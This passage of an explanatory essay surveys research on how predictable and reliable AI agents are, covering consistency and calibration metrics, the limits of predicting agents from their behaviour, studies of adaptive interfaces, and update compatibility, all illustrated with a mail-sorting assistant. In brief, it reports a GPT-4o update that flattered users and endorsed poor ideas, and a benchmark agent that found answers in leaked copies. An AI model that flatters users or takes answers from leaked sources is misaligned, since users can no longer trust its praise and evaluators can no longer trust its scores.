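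A user who only wants the bill in the right folder may not care about the order of the steps. The order matters more to someone who watches the assistant work and wants to stop it before a particular step, or who has to audit what it did.

Resource consistency covers time, money and the number of calls to a model or tool. For each resource, the tester divides the standard deviation over successful runs by the mean, then averages these ratios. The score is e to the power of minus that average. If every resource has a standard deviation of 20 per cent of its mean, the score is about 0.82.

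All these measures compare runs with the same history and learned parameters, so they cannot detect changes that come from learning. A tester would have to repeat the original tasks as the agent's memory grows to detect those changes. Rabanser and colleagues recommend regular retesting.

### Confidence that separates successes from failures

An agent's confidence is calibrated if it matches its success rate, so that about 80 per cent of the tasks it rates at 80 per cent succeed. To measure calibration, a tester sorts N tasks into bins by stated confidence. If bin b holds n_b tasks, with average confidence c̄_b and success rate ȳ_b, then

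calibration = 1 − Σ_b (n_b/N) · |ȳ_b − c̄_b|

Discrimination measures whether confidence is higher for successes than for failures. The tester pairs every success with every failure and calculates the share of pairs in which the success had the higher confidence. A score of 1 means some confidence threshold separates all the successes from all the failures, while 0.5 is the score expected from random ratings.

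The Brier score combines the two. If c is the confidence in a task and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the study's version is 1 minus the average of (c − y)². Exaggerating in either direction lowers the score on average, so an agent does best by reporting the probability its evidence supports.

Suppose two assistants each file ten messages and get seven right. One rates every message at 70 per cent. The other gives 95 per cent to the seven it got right and 30 per cent to the three it got wrong. These ratings come from an illustration by Rabanser and colleagues, and with ten messages they give the following scores, counting a tie as half a correct pair:

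| | 70% for every message | 95% when right, 30% when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Discrimination | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Brier score | 0.79 | 0.97 |

The perfectly calibrated assistant is much less useful because its user knows that about three messages in ten are in the wrong folder, but not which ones. With the other assistant, she can find all the mistakes by checking every message rated below 50 per cent, even though its percentages are slightly off. The mail clerk's "tell-me" and "do-it" thresholds need discrimination for the same reason.

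In the study, each agent rated its confidence after finishing a task. A prompt asked it to consider whether it had met errors or ambiguities and to reply with a number from 0 to 100. The rating can help a user decide whether to check the result, but it comes too late to help her decide whether to delegate the task. Other methods, such as inspecting the model's internal probabilities or training a separate program to predict failures, may work better. Rabanser and colleagues chose self-assessment because people who use the leading models through ordinary interfaces cannot access the models' internals, and because the alternatives require extra data or cost.

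### Results for fifteen models

The final version of the study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. It used 165 questions from GAIA, which require several steps of web browsing, calculation or file reading. The other benchmark, τ-bench, simulates customer service for an airline, and an agent completes a task successfully if the booking database ends up in the correct state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the study used only the remaining 26. Each agent attempted each task five times at temperature zero, except for reasoning models, which ran at their default settings because users can't set their temperature.

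In Princeton's table of scores, outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. The least accurate agent, which succeeded only 16.7 per cent of the time, scored 0.80, while the lowest-scoring agent was 50.3 per cent accurate. This is consistent with the formula, under which an agent can score high by failing reliably. Comparing how often agents solve a task at least once with how often they solve it every time avoids this problem, and that comparison also showed a substantial gap for all the models.

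All 15 agents repeated the proportions of their action types more consistently (0.77 to 0.90) than the order of their actions (0.58 to 0.78). Costs also varied, especially on GAIA, where the agents had to use the open web.

Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and frequently less consistent, although they generally did better on calibration and robustness. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways of solving a task and so varies more between runs. This is plausible, but the study did not test it. Smaller models may also be more consistent partly because they fail the same hard tasks every time.

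The final version added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All four were noticeably more accurate than earlier models. Their reliability (the average of their consistency, confidence and robustness scores) improved slightly on τ-bench, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Princeton had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8, so the pattern may not hold for the newest models.

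Calibration has improved more than discrimination. In the table, calibration ranges from 0.36 to 0.93, but no agent's discrimination is above 0.75. The most accurate agent, which got 80 per cent of tasks correct, scored 0.54 on discrimination, barely better than random ratings. On GAIA, discrimination hardly improved over two years and fell in some of the latest models. On τ-bench it generally rose, but from such a low level that most models' ratings were still not useful for telling which tasks had failed. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. A user who set a do-it threshold on the other models' ratings would get little protection from it.

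The agents were also sensitive to wording. Several models became markedly less accurate on GAIA when the researchers rephrased instructions in the casual style of real users, with abbreviations and typos. A user who writes "pls put hotel stuff in travel" one day and a full sentence the next believes she has made the same request. Consistency scores for identical prompts do not measure this sensitivity.

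One of the study's benchmarks has only 26 tasks, so a few of them can change a score considerably. The study also ran each benchmark with only one set of surrounding software, which can distort the results. While preparing the final version, the researchers found that their GAIA agent could get the correct answers from a stored file and from copies of the benchmark online. The agent also failed every task with an Excel spreadsheet because a software component was missing, and each of those failures would have counted as perfectly consistent. The researchers have fixed both problems.

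In their blog post, Rabanser and colleagues doubt that language-model agents are on course to become accurate enough for consistency to stop mattering. They argue that agents acting alone in high-stakes settings would need 99.9 to 99.999 per cent accuracy before unpredictable failures became tolerable. The required level depends on how much harm a mistake would do. An assistant that files 50 messages a day with 99 per cent accuracy misplaces one every two days on average. That is a small nuisance if the message is a newsletter, but if it could be a tax demand, the user still has to look through every folder.

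### Whether people can predict an agent's successes

The direct way to measure predictability is to ask people to forecast what the agent will do and compare their forecasts with what it does. A tester could show a user new messages, ask her which folder the assistant will choose and how sure she is, and apply the same calibration, discrimination and Brier formulas to her answers. Her forecasts should be more accurate than a simple rule, such as always naming the most common folder. Otherwise, she has learned little about the assistant.

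In most research on language models, people predict whether a model will succeed rather than exactly what it will do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied what people infer from a single answer. Respondents first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question, and revised their estimate. The survey, which did not name any model, collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks.

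Most randomly chosen pairs of questions did not change people's estimates, so the researchers gradually concentrated on pairs that were more likely to. They trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change an estimate. Given one pair that changed an estimate and one that did not, BERT ranked them correctly about 81 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for a baseline given only whether the first answer was right. People therefore generalise in fairly regular ways. BERT predicted that people are more likely to change their minds after seeing a wrong answer than after a right one.

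These regular habits can mislead people about a model that never changes. In an example from the study, two models can do arithmetic. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but not easier single-variable calculus. A user who tries the first model discovers its limits and gives it only arithmetic. A user who sees the second model solve a multivariable problem reasonably assumes that it can do all mathematics. If she then gives it equal numbers of arithmetic, single-variable and multivariable questions, it gets the single-variable third wrong, while the first model makes no mistakes on the questions its user gives it. The second model is at least as good on every question, but its user gets worse results because she can't tell where it fails.

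Vafa and colleagues found real cases of this kind with Llama-2 70B, an open model from Meta. After it correctly tracked which positions football players held following a series of swaps, people became more confident that it would solve a second, almost identically worded puzzle, but it got that one wrong.

To compare models, the researchers scored how well people's estimates matched each model's performance. If b is a person's estimate that the model will answer correctly, and y is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, the score for one question is

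y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

which they then average and rescale to lie between 0 and 1. The weight α sets how much wrong answers count. It corresponds to a user who relies on the model only if her estimate is at least α/(1 + α), so α = 1 means a threshold of 50 per cent and α = 99 a threshold of 99 per cent. Of eight models, GPT-4 scored best at the 50 per cent threshold, with 0.569, and worst at 99 per cent, with 0.379. The best model at the 99 per cent threshold was Alpaca, a small early model that answers far fewer questions correctly.

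The scores behind this reversal differ by only 0.013 from best to worst at the strict threshold, and they come from 500 sampled pairs of questions, with BERT's estimates in place of people's. At that threshold, almost all of the score depends on questions the model got wrong. The figures imply that people would have given all eight models a roughly 60 per cent chance of being right on those questions. This is better evidence that people have difficulty foreseeing errors in general than that GPT-4 is especially misleading. The survey also measures a first impression from one answer, while someone who has used an assistant for months has much more evidence.

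People also expect a system that can do hard things to manage easy ones. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) found in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* that this expectation is partly right, because questions that people find easy are also easier for language models. But making the models larger and training them to follow instructions did not produce a range of easy questions on which users could safely stop checking the answers. In AlphaGalileo's press release on the study, *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, Schellaert adds that users tend to rely on the models too much and miss wrong answers at various levels of difficulty. Asking users to check the output would therefore not solve the problem.

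Both studies tested models that are now several generations old. Newer models are much better, but higher accuracy alone does not make the remaining errors easier to predict. In their 2026 research agenda, Rabanser and colleagues still list as an open question whether users perceive an agent's reliability accurately, and they call for studies that follow users over time.

### From one setting to another

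Even perfect knowledge of how an agent has behaved may not be enough to predict what it will do in a new setting. Suppose an assistant has filed every hotel bill under Receipts, and every bill has come from a hotel's own address with the word "invoice" in the subject line. The assistant may be sorting by sender or by subject. Both rules give the same result for every message the user has seen, so rerunning the old messages can't show which one it uses. If a travel agency starts forwarding the bills with "invoice" still in the subject line, the two rules will give different results, because only the subject rule will file them under Receipts.

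In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out exactly when this problem arises for an agent that makes whichever decision its world model predicts will turn out best. They assume that the agent is grounded, meaning that its world model gives the correct probabilities for the effects of each decision in the setting where it learned. They also assume that the observer knows all these probabilities and the agent's goal, which is far more than an actual user knows.

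The paper's example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Patients fall into five equally common types, which differ in ways that nobody observes. Blood pressure, which also affects the outcome, is 1 in two types and 0 in the other three. In ordinary use, treatment 0 helps 40 per cent of patients and treatment 1 helps 60 per cent. The hospital now wants to use the system for patients who take a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to 1.

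Bellot and colleagues construct two environment models that the system might have learned. Both reproduce the observed data exactly, including how often each combination of blood pressure and outcome occurs under each treatment. They differ only in what would happen to the three types of patient whose blood pressure is normally 0 if something raised it to 1:

| Share of patients helped | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
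|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients, both models | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

A system with the first model would choose treatment 1 for patients on the drug, and a system with the second would choose treatment 0. The hospital cannot learn which model its system has from any amount of data on ordinary patients, because those data never include the three types of patient with a blood pressure of 1. Even if the system were deterministic, with an outcome consistency of 1, the hospital could not predict its choice.

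The general result is a test for whether an observer can rule out a decision. Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable in a new setting if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if only one remains possible. In the simplest case, where the change fixes some variable at the value z and the agent has no other information about the patient, the observer can rule out decision d* if there is another decision d for which

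P_d(z, success) > P_d*(z, success) + 1 − P_d*(z)

P_d(z, success) is the share of cases that had the value z and turned out well under decision d, and P_d*(z) is the share that had the value z under d*. The left side assumes the worst for d, that every case that did not already have the value z turns out badly. The right side assumes the best for d*, that all such cases turn out well. If d still does better than d*, it does better under every environment model that fits the data.

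In the medical example, the left side for treatment 1 is 0.4 and the right side for treatment 0 is 0.2 + 1 − 0.4 = 0.8, so the hospital can't rule out treatment 0. It can't rule out treatment 1 either. The main reason is that only 40 per cent of ordinary patients have a blood pressure of 1. Suppose more than two thirds of them did, and treatment 1 still helped all the patients with that blood pressure while treatment 0 helped half. The inequality would then hold, and the hospital could be certain that the system would choose treatment 1. An agent is therefore easier to predict in a new setting if the setting resembles situations that were already common.

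Bellot and colleagues prove a stronger limit for when the agent learns that something has changed but the observer doesn't know how it changed. The observer then cannot rule out any decision, whatever the earlier data were.

These limits are worst-case because they count every environment model that fits the data as equally possible, however contrived. A developer who knows how an agent was built may have good reason to dismiss most of these models. Knowing which variables influence which others also narrows the range, as does watching the agent in several settings where something has been deliberately changed. Other departures from the assumptions make prediction harder, because more decisions remain possible if the agent's beliefs are slightly wrong or it pursues something merely correlated with the goal the observer measures.

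The mail assistant's user could test which rule it follows by sending it a hotel bill without the word "invoice", and then an invoice from someone who isn't a hotel. If the assistant doesn't learn from the tests themselves, she would find out more about its rule from these two messages than from another year of ordinary hotel bills.

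## How users learn what to expect, and how updates break it

Most people learn what to expect from their mail assistant through ordinary use rather than by sending it test messages, and they have to relearn some of it whenever the assistant changes. Designers have disagreed since the 1990s about whether users should have to do this.

### Direct manipulation or delegation

Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes, who had helped build the mail clerk, debated the question at two conferences in 1997. Excerpts appeared as *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997).

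Shneiderman argued for direct manipulation, his term for interfaces in which the user points at things on the screen, acts in small reversible steps and sees each result within about a tenth of a second. In his FilmFinder, for example, each film was a dot on a chart, and dragging a slider for running time made the longer films disappear at once. He argued that people who use such a display understand it and know what their actions will do, so they can take responsibility for the outcome. He feared that agents would blur that responsibility. He also pointed to aircraft cockpits and nuclear control rooms, where operators who are unsure what an automatic system will do tend to switch it off, even if it could help.

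The printed version includes a story about someone who photographed the debate with Shneiderman's camera. Almost every picture came out blurred. The autofocus worked on a narrow area in the centre of the frame, and the photographer, who didn't know this, had let that area fall on the poster behind the speakers.

Maes replied that direct manipulation suited an older kind of computer, on which everything stayed where its owner had put it. The web changed constantly without any action by the user, most new users had no training, and they had more and more to keep track of. At some point they would have to delegate. She said she would not repair her own car even if the engine had a perfect interface, and was happy to leave that to a mechanic. One of her group's agents sold second-hand goods on the same principle. A student could tell it to ask $12 for a CD, accept no less than $9 and finish within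 two months. He knew that any selling price would fall between $9 and $12, but couldn't predict it exactly.

Maes had chosen tasks in which mistakes do little harm, such as suggesting web pages, because she thought it would be very hard to build an agent that was always right. She also agreed that users must be able to understand an agent and bypass it, and that agents need good conventional interfaces alongside them. Shneiderman conceded "half a point" in return. He had no objection to adaptation "below the table", as in a car engine that adjusts itself to the temperature while the pedal keeps doing the same thing. But a mail assistant can't hide all of its learning from the user, because what it learns determines where the mail goes.

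### Experiments with menus and toolbars

Shneiderman closed by asking for controlled studies instead of argument. Findlater and McGrenere ran one with 27 students, reported in *A Comparison of Static, Adaptive, and Adaptable Menus* (2004). They used split menus, which have a few items above a dividing line for quick access and the rest below. In the static version, the top four items never changed. In the adaptable version, the student chose them, and in the adaptive version, the software chose them from the items the student had used most often and most recently. The students made the same 200 selections twice with each version, and the researchers analysed the second round. The selections came from an office worker's real use of Microsoft Word, with the command names disguised.

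The students took 307 seconds on average with the static menu, 319 with the adaptable one and 332 with the adaptive one. The static menu was significantly faster than the adaptive one regardless of which one the students used first, and six students complained that the adaptive menu was inconsistent. Even so, only four students liked the static menu best, while 15 preferred the adaptable menu and eight preferred the adaptive one.

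The static menu had an advantage that a real product could not have, because the researchers knew in advance which four items would come up most often and put them at the top. The 22 students who properly customised the adaptable menu were as fast with it as with the static menu, at 301 seconds, and 26 seconds faster than with the adaptive menu. But the students spent an average of 142 seconds customising. The time saved over the adaptive menu would make up for this after roughly 1,100 selections, or about five months of the office worker's menu use.

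The experiment can't explain why the adaptive menu was slower. The software may have promoted the wrong items, or the students may have lost time because they couldn't tell where an item would be. In 2008, Gajos, Everitt and colleagues varied accuracy and predictability separately in *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces*. Their 23 participants saw a picture of a button and had to find and click that button in a modified version of Word. The button was always in a menu and sometimes also on an extra toolbar, which held eight buttons and changed as they worked.

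In the predictable conditions, the toolbar held the eight most recently used buttons, a rule that most participants worked out. In the others its contents changed at random, to simulate the worst case of an algorithm that nobody can understand. The researchers also fixed the sequence of buttons so that the toolbar held the right one either 50 or 70 per cent of the time. Every participant did 60 clicks in each of the four conditions, then rated the toolbar from 1 to 7:

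| | Random, 50% accurate | Predictable, 50% accurate | Random, 70% accurate | Predictable, 70% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken (seconds) | 196 | 199 | 176 | 177 |
| Used the toolbar when it had the button | 69% | 73% | 89% | 84% |
| "In control" | 3.19 | 4.41 | 4.27 | 5.05 |
| Knew when it would have the button | 1.95 | 3.24 | 2.64 | 4.24 |
| "Frustrating" | 4.23 | 3.50 | 2.55 | 2.73 |

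Greater accuracy cut completion time by about 20 seconds, or 10 per cent, and made people use the toolbar more. Predictability had no significant effect on time or toolbar use. It raised people's ratings of how in control they felt by a full point on average, but accuracy raised them by almost as much. Gajos and colleagues had expected predictability to matter more than accuracy for satisfaction and toolbar use. Participants found the random toolbar at 70 per cent accuracy more useful and less frustrating than the predictable one at 50 per cent, and they finished sooner with it.

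This supports Maes, but only for the kind of task she had in mind. When the toolbar was wrong, participants wasted only a glance, whereas a misfiled bill can lead to a late fee, and a mistake in one of Shneiderman's control rooms can do far more harm. Each set of clicks took two and a half to five minutes, too short for participants to form the habits that an unpredictable interface would disrupt. The random toolbar is also a doubtful substitute for a learned one. A toolbar that has learned from its user may be easier to anticipate than a random one, because the user can guess what it will offer from what they usually do. It may also be harder to get used to, because its rule can change as it learns.

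Participants did not find even the predictable toolbar very predictable. Their average agreement that they knew when it would have what they needed was at most 4.24 out of 7. To predict its contents, they had to remember the last eight buttons as well as know the rule. Eye-tracking of some participants in extra sessions suggests that the rule still helped a little. They looked at the toolbar in vain 34 per cent of the time when it was predictable and 41 per cent when it was random, although the sample was small.

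The way an interface presents its changes matters too. Two years earlier, Gajos, Czerwinski and colleagues, in *Exploring the Design Space for Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces*, compared a toolbar that copied useful buttons with one that moved them out of their menus, which shifted the buttons around them. In a test with eight experienced users, only the copying version was significantly faster than an interface that never changed, even though the moving version should have saved more effort because it promoted only the buttons that were hard to reach. The researchers attributed the copying version's success to leaving the familiar parts of the screen unchanged. A mail assistant could do the same by showing its suggested folders in a separate strip and keeping the full list in its usual order.

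They also suspected that frequent changes make an interface less predictable. Split menus did well in a 1994 study where they changed at most once per session, but badly in Findlater and McGrenere's study, where they could change after every selection. The two studies differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

A system's accuracy also affects how quickly people use its correct suggestions. Tsandilas and schraefel (2005), in *An Empirical Assessment of Adaptation Techniques*, asked 12 people to find a country in a list of 50, in which the software had highlighted four or eight names. When the highlights always included the right country, people took 2.31 seconds on average to select it. The average time to select a correctly highlighted country rose to 2.54 seconds when the highlights were right 80 per cent of the time, and to 2.70 seconds at 60 per cent. These averages understate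 the delay, because people more often missed the highlighted country and went through the whole list when accuracy was lower, and the researchers capped their times. Nine of the 12 also believed that the 60 per cent version was wrong more than half the time.

The highlights followed no pattern, so people could respond to the errors only by trusting all the suggestions less. If the errors had a pattern, users could learn it and keep trusting the other suggestions.

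### Learning where an agent goes wrong

A user needs to learn the agent's error boundary, the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi et al., 2019) defines it as a function f(x, h(x)) that is true if the model's output h(x) is correct for the input x, and false otherwise. This differs from the model's decision boundary. A mail assistant's decision boundary separates the messages it files under Receipts from those it files under Travel, while its error boundary separates the messages it files correctly from those it misfiles.

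The corresponding part of the user's mental model is a function m(x′) that describes when she trusts the agent, where x′ is the set of features she can see. These may differ from the features the agent uses. Where m and f disagree, she either accepts a wrong answer or needlessly redoes a right one.

To study how people learn this boundary, Bansal and colleagues built a game around an imaginary assembly line. An AI system called Marvin classifies each passing object as defective or not, and the player either accepts its answer or presses a button to compute the right one. Accepting a correct answer earns 4 cents, accepting a wrong one loses 16, and computing earns nothing. With these payoffs, a player should accept only if Marvin is at least 80 per cent likely to be right, since 0.8 × 4 = 0.2 × 16. What makes an object defective is random, so players can't learn to judge the objects themselves.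 They can do well only by learning when Marvin is wrong. The researchers hired 25 online workers for each condition and excluded the bottom quarter by performance, to remove people who weren't really trying.

One worker's record shows how uneven the learning can be. Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. After losing money on a small red circle, the worker began to override Marvin on small red circles but kept accepting its answers on small blue ones, which cost her 16 cents each time. She eventually learned to override those too, but then made a mistake on another small red circle. It took her about 45 rounds to act as if only size and shape mattered. Her first rule was too narrow, but other players may make the opposite mistake and distrust everything small.

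Workers earned less when the boundary was more complicated. They earned more if Marvin failed on a single combination, such as red squares, than if it failed on two, such as red squares and small circles. They also tended to earn less when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible patterns to consider.

Workers found unreliable patterns even harder to learn. In some conditions, Marvin was always right outside the boundary but failed on only 85 or 70 per cent of the objects inside it. Workers still improved over time, though they took longer to trust Marvin. In another condition, Marvin failed on 85 per cent of the objects inside the boundary and 15 per cent of those outside it, and the share of workers who made the best choice stayed close to half. This may be partly because accepting Marvin's answer outside the boundary now earned only 1 cent on average (0.85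 × 4 − 0.15 × 16) instead of 4, so workers had much less to gain from learning the pattern.

A deterministic agent can seem as unreliable as one that errs at random if its errors depend on something the user doesn't notice, such as the number of characters in a message.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that developers choosing between two models of similar accuracy should prefer the one with simpler and more regular errors, and that a slightly less accurate model can be the better choice. The reasoning is sound, but the game made learning easier than it usually is. Players found out after every round whether they had chosen well, while a user whose bill goes to the wrong folder may not notice for weeks. Excluding the lowest scorers may also have removed people who tried and failed to find the pattern. Evidence from other settings is still limited, and *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that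 few earlier studies had compared different patterns of AI errors.

### When an update moves the errors

Once a user has learned an agent's error boundary, a better version of the agent can leave her worse off. Suppose the old model is right on 80 of every 100 cases, and its user knows which 20 it gets wrong. The new model is right on 90. It corrects 18 of the old model's errors but gets 8 cases wrong that the old model got right.

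The measure that Bansal and colleagues use for such updates is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new one keeps:

compatibility = (cases both models get right) / (cases the old model got right)

Here it is 72/80 = 0.9. Accuracy has risen by ten percentage points, but one in ten of the answers the user had learned to rely on is now wrong.

Under the payoffs from the Marvin game, the update halves the user's earnings even though it makes the model more accurate. With the old model, she accepts the 80 good answers and computes the other 20 herself, earning 80 × 4 = 320 cents. After the update, she accepts the same 80 cases, but only 72 are right and 8 are wrong, so she earns 72 × 4 − 8 × 16 = 160 cents. She gains nothing from the 18 improvements because she is still computing those cases herself.

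If she learned the new boundary perfectly, she would earn 360 cents per 100 cases, 40 more than before the update. But if she lost 160 cents over the 100 cases she needed to learn it, she would need another 400 cases to make up the loss, and if updates were frequent, she might never get that many. She would be better protected if she noticed the change at once and started checking everything, but her experience has given her no reason to do so.

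In a separate study with the same game, also from 2019, Bansal and colleagues found that this can happen with real people: a more accurate but incompatible update could make the human and the AI perform worse together. Their remedy is to change what the new model optimises in training. Training normally minimises a total loss, a measure of how wrong the model is over all its examples. They add a penalty for errors on the examples that the old model got right:

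total loss = (loss on all examples) + λ × (loss on examples the old model got right)

The weight λ (lambda) sets how much compatibility matters. At 0, the old model has no effect on training. At 1, an error on a case the old model got right counts twice as much as any other error.

A more cautious update might be right on only 87 cases but break just one of the original 80, giving it a compatibility of 79/80, or about 0.99. If each error counts as a loss of 1, the update above has a total loss of 10 + 8λ and the cautious one 13 + λ, so the cautious update has the lower loss once λ exceeds 3/7, or about 0.43. A user who hasn't noticed the cautious update would earn 79 × 4 − 16 = 300 cents, nearly as much as with the old model. One who learned its new boundary perfectly would earn 348 cents, compared with 360 from the more accurate update. The cautious update therefore suits people who are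 slow to notice changes. People who can study the new version before they rely on it may be better off with the more accurate one.

When the same group tried the method on predictions of reoffending, deaths in hospital and credit risk, they found that ordinary updates were not automatically compatible with earlier models. The penalty let developers choose how much accuracy to give up for compatibility.

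The penalty protects every case the old model got right, whether or not anyone had learned to rely on it. It doesn't cover the cases the old model got wrong, so a user who learned to handle those herself may go on doing so when the new version could do them for her. The penalty also needs an old version to compare with, and an agent that learns continuously changes in many small steps. If each version keeps 99 per cent of its predecessor's correct answers, the fiftieth could in the worst case keep only about 60 per cent of the first one's. A developer would have to compare each new version with the one whose behaviour the user had learned.

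### Reactions to changed chat assistants

Compatibility in this sense applies only where each case has a right answer. Much of what people ask a chat assistant has no right answer, and they come to expect its tone and way of working as well as its mistakes.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it had begun to flatter them and endorse poor ideas, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company acknowledged that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. A user may like each agreeable answer but no longer be able to tell whether the assistant's praise means anything.

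That August, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and at first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The new model was more capable on many tasks, but a number of users objected strongly, some because they missed GPT-4o's warmer manner and others because they had built their working routines around it. OpenAI soon restored it as an option for paying users.

The August case is closer to the problem of incompatible updates, because the replacement was better in general but worse at some things people relied on. In April, users disliked the new behaviour itself and would probably have disliked it in a new product too. Neither case shows how much predictability matters. People who were fond of GPT-4o would have missed it even if they had known exactly how GPT-5 would behave. Those who complain publicly also may not be typical users.

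Keeping the old version available lets users choose when to relearn what to expect, which no training penalty can do. But this freezes only the weights, and an assistant's stored notes would keep changing.

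## How models of the user and environment narrow what the agent does

An assistant that keeps learning can still be easy to anticipate in one respect if its user knows what it won't do. A hard limit removes an action from the agent's options, as when a mail program gives the assistant no way to delete messages. A model-based choice leaves the action available, but the agent never prefers it because its user model implies that the user wouldn't want it.

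An assistant that cannot delete mail and one that expects its user to hate losing mail both leave every message in place, so the user may notice no difference between them for months. If she then deletes two hundred old newsletters by hand, the assistant that expected her to object may soon start deleting newsletters too, while the one without a delete function still can't. A language model can likewise attempt an action that only its instructions forbid, but software that blocks the action enforces the limit whatever the model generates.

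Bellot and colleagues showed that someone who has only watched an agent's past behaviour often cannot rule out any decision in a new setting. With an enforced limit, the user can rule out the decisions that the limit blocks, even without data.

### Choosing among the permitted actions

Both kinds of narrowing appear in one general rule. In situation s, the agent chooses the permitted action with the highest expected value over its beliefs about the user:

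a* = argmax over a in C(s) of Σ_g b(g) · U(s, a, g)

C(s) is the set of permitted actions, b(g) is the probability the agent assigns to the user having goal g, and U(s, a, g) is the value of taking action a if the user has that goal. Hard limits shrink C(s). The user model supplies b and the user's priorities. The environment model represents what the agent's actions do and which of them are possible or permitted. It supplies the consequences whose value U measures.

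*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a program that read the messages a user opened in Microsoft Outlook and offered to put meetings in her calendar. A classifier trained on about 1,000 messages estimated the probability that the user wanted this help. Depending on that probability, LookOut did nothing, asked whether she wanted it, or filled in an appointment without asking.

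The mail assistant has the same three options when it considers deleting a newsletter. Say that deleting it is worth 1 if the user wants it gone and −1 if she doesn't. Asking first is worth 0.6 if she wants it gone, since the question takes up some of her time, and −0.1 if she doesn't. Doing nothing is worth 0 either way. If p is the probability that she wants the newsletter gone, the expected values are

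delete: p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

ask: 0.6p − 0.1(1 − p) = 0.7p − 0.1

do nothing: 0

Asking is better than doing nothing when p is above 1/7, or about 0.14. Deleting is better than asking when 2p − 1 exceeds 0.7p − 0.1, which happens when p is above 0.9/1.3, or about 0.69. The assistant therefore ignores the newsletter when p is below 0.14, asks when it is between 0.14 and 0.69, and deletes when it is above 0.69. If it could not ask, it would delete when p is above 0.5. Horvitz used values from 0 to 1, but stretching or shifting the whole scale does not change the thresholds.

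The thresholds change when the values depend on context. Horvitz points out that an unwanted interruption is worse when the user is absorbed in another task, and that failing to help is worse when she is in a hurry. In a busy week, the mail assistant's user might not notice a wrong deletion until it was too late. If that makes an unwanted deletion worth −2, the threshold for deleting rises to about 0.83. The assistant would then ask about a newsletter with a probability of 0.75 in a busy week, but delete it without asking in a quiet one.

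A ban on deleting without confirmation has these effects under the original values:

| Probability that she wants it gone | Delete | Ask | Do nothing | Choice without the ban | Choice with the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.80 | −0.03 | 0 | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| 0.40 | −0.20 | 0.18 | 0 | Ask | Ask |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0 | Delete | Ask |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0 | Delete | Ask |

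The ban doesn't change what the assistant does at estimates up to 0.69. Above that, the assistant asks instead of deleting, which lowers the expected value if the estimate is right. At 0.90, for example, the expected value falls from 0.80 to 0.53.

The ban guarantees that the assistant will never delete a newsletter without asking, whatever the probability. The user can rely on this without knowing the assistant's estimate, its thresholds or how busy it assumes she is. The guarantee holds while the assistant is exploring and also when its estimate is wrong. If it puts the probability at 0.9 when it is really 0.3, deleting is worth −0.4 on average and asking is worth 0.11. The ban doesn't make the assistant fully predictable, because the user still can't tell whether it will ask about a given newsletter or leave it alone.

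### Predicting what an action will do

The effect of a ban on deletion depends on what counts as deleting. If the folder called Later empties itself every 30 days, moving a message there eventually deletes it. To prevent this, the ban must cover any loss of messages, not just use of the delete command, and the environment model must include the fact that the folder empties itself.

Designers can build a model of consequences from experiments. In *When Actions Have Consequences*, Jameson, Großmann-Hutter and colleagues built one for a program that reads instructions aloud to someone setting options in a dialog box. Giving several instructions at once is faster than waiting for the user to confirm each step, but she may forget some. The researchers measured both effects in 24 students, who carried out two, three or four instructions with or without a distracting second task. Students did worst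 when given four instructions at once with the distraction, making at least one error 46.6 per cent of the time.

From these data, the researchers derived a rule based on how many seconds of extra work it is worth spending to avoid an error. With three instructions and no distraction, the program bundles them unless avoiding an error is worth more than 30 seconds. With the distraction, the limit drops to five seconds. The whole rule fits in a small table, and a user could learn that she generally gets instructions one at a time when she has a lot to remember or something else to do.

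The policy was no longer so simple when the researchers let the program plan a whole sequence and watch whether the user carried out each step correctly. With eight instructions, a distracted user and an error weighted as equal to three to seven seconds of time, the best policy was to give four instructions at once and the other four one by one. If the user made a mistake, the program would deliver all the remaining instructions in the largest bundles it could, because the calculation treated several errors as no worse than one and so gave it no reason to prevent more. A user who was already struggling would then get several instructions at once. Although every choice followed from a fixed rule and a carefully measured model, a user would still have had trouble foreseeing it. Jameson and colleagues acknowledge that the results of such planning "are not always easy to predict".

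### What different user models let an agent rule out

User models also differ in how much they assume about the person. *Interactive AI with a Theory of Mind* (Çelikok, Peltola and colleagues, 2019) sorts them into four levels by how active the user is in each. The same event, such as the user moving a hotel bill from Receipts to Travel, means something different at each level.

At level 1, the designer prescribes how users behave, and the model does not learn from the interaction. If the designer prescribes that people keep bills under Receipts, the agent rules out Travel for everyone, and a user's correction has no effect. Even a detailed simulation of human memory and attention, if prescribed in this way, can hardly allow for differences between people.

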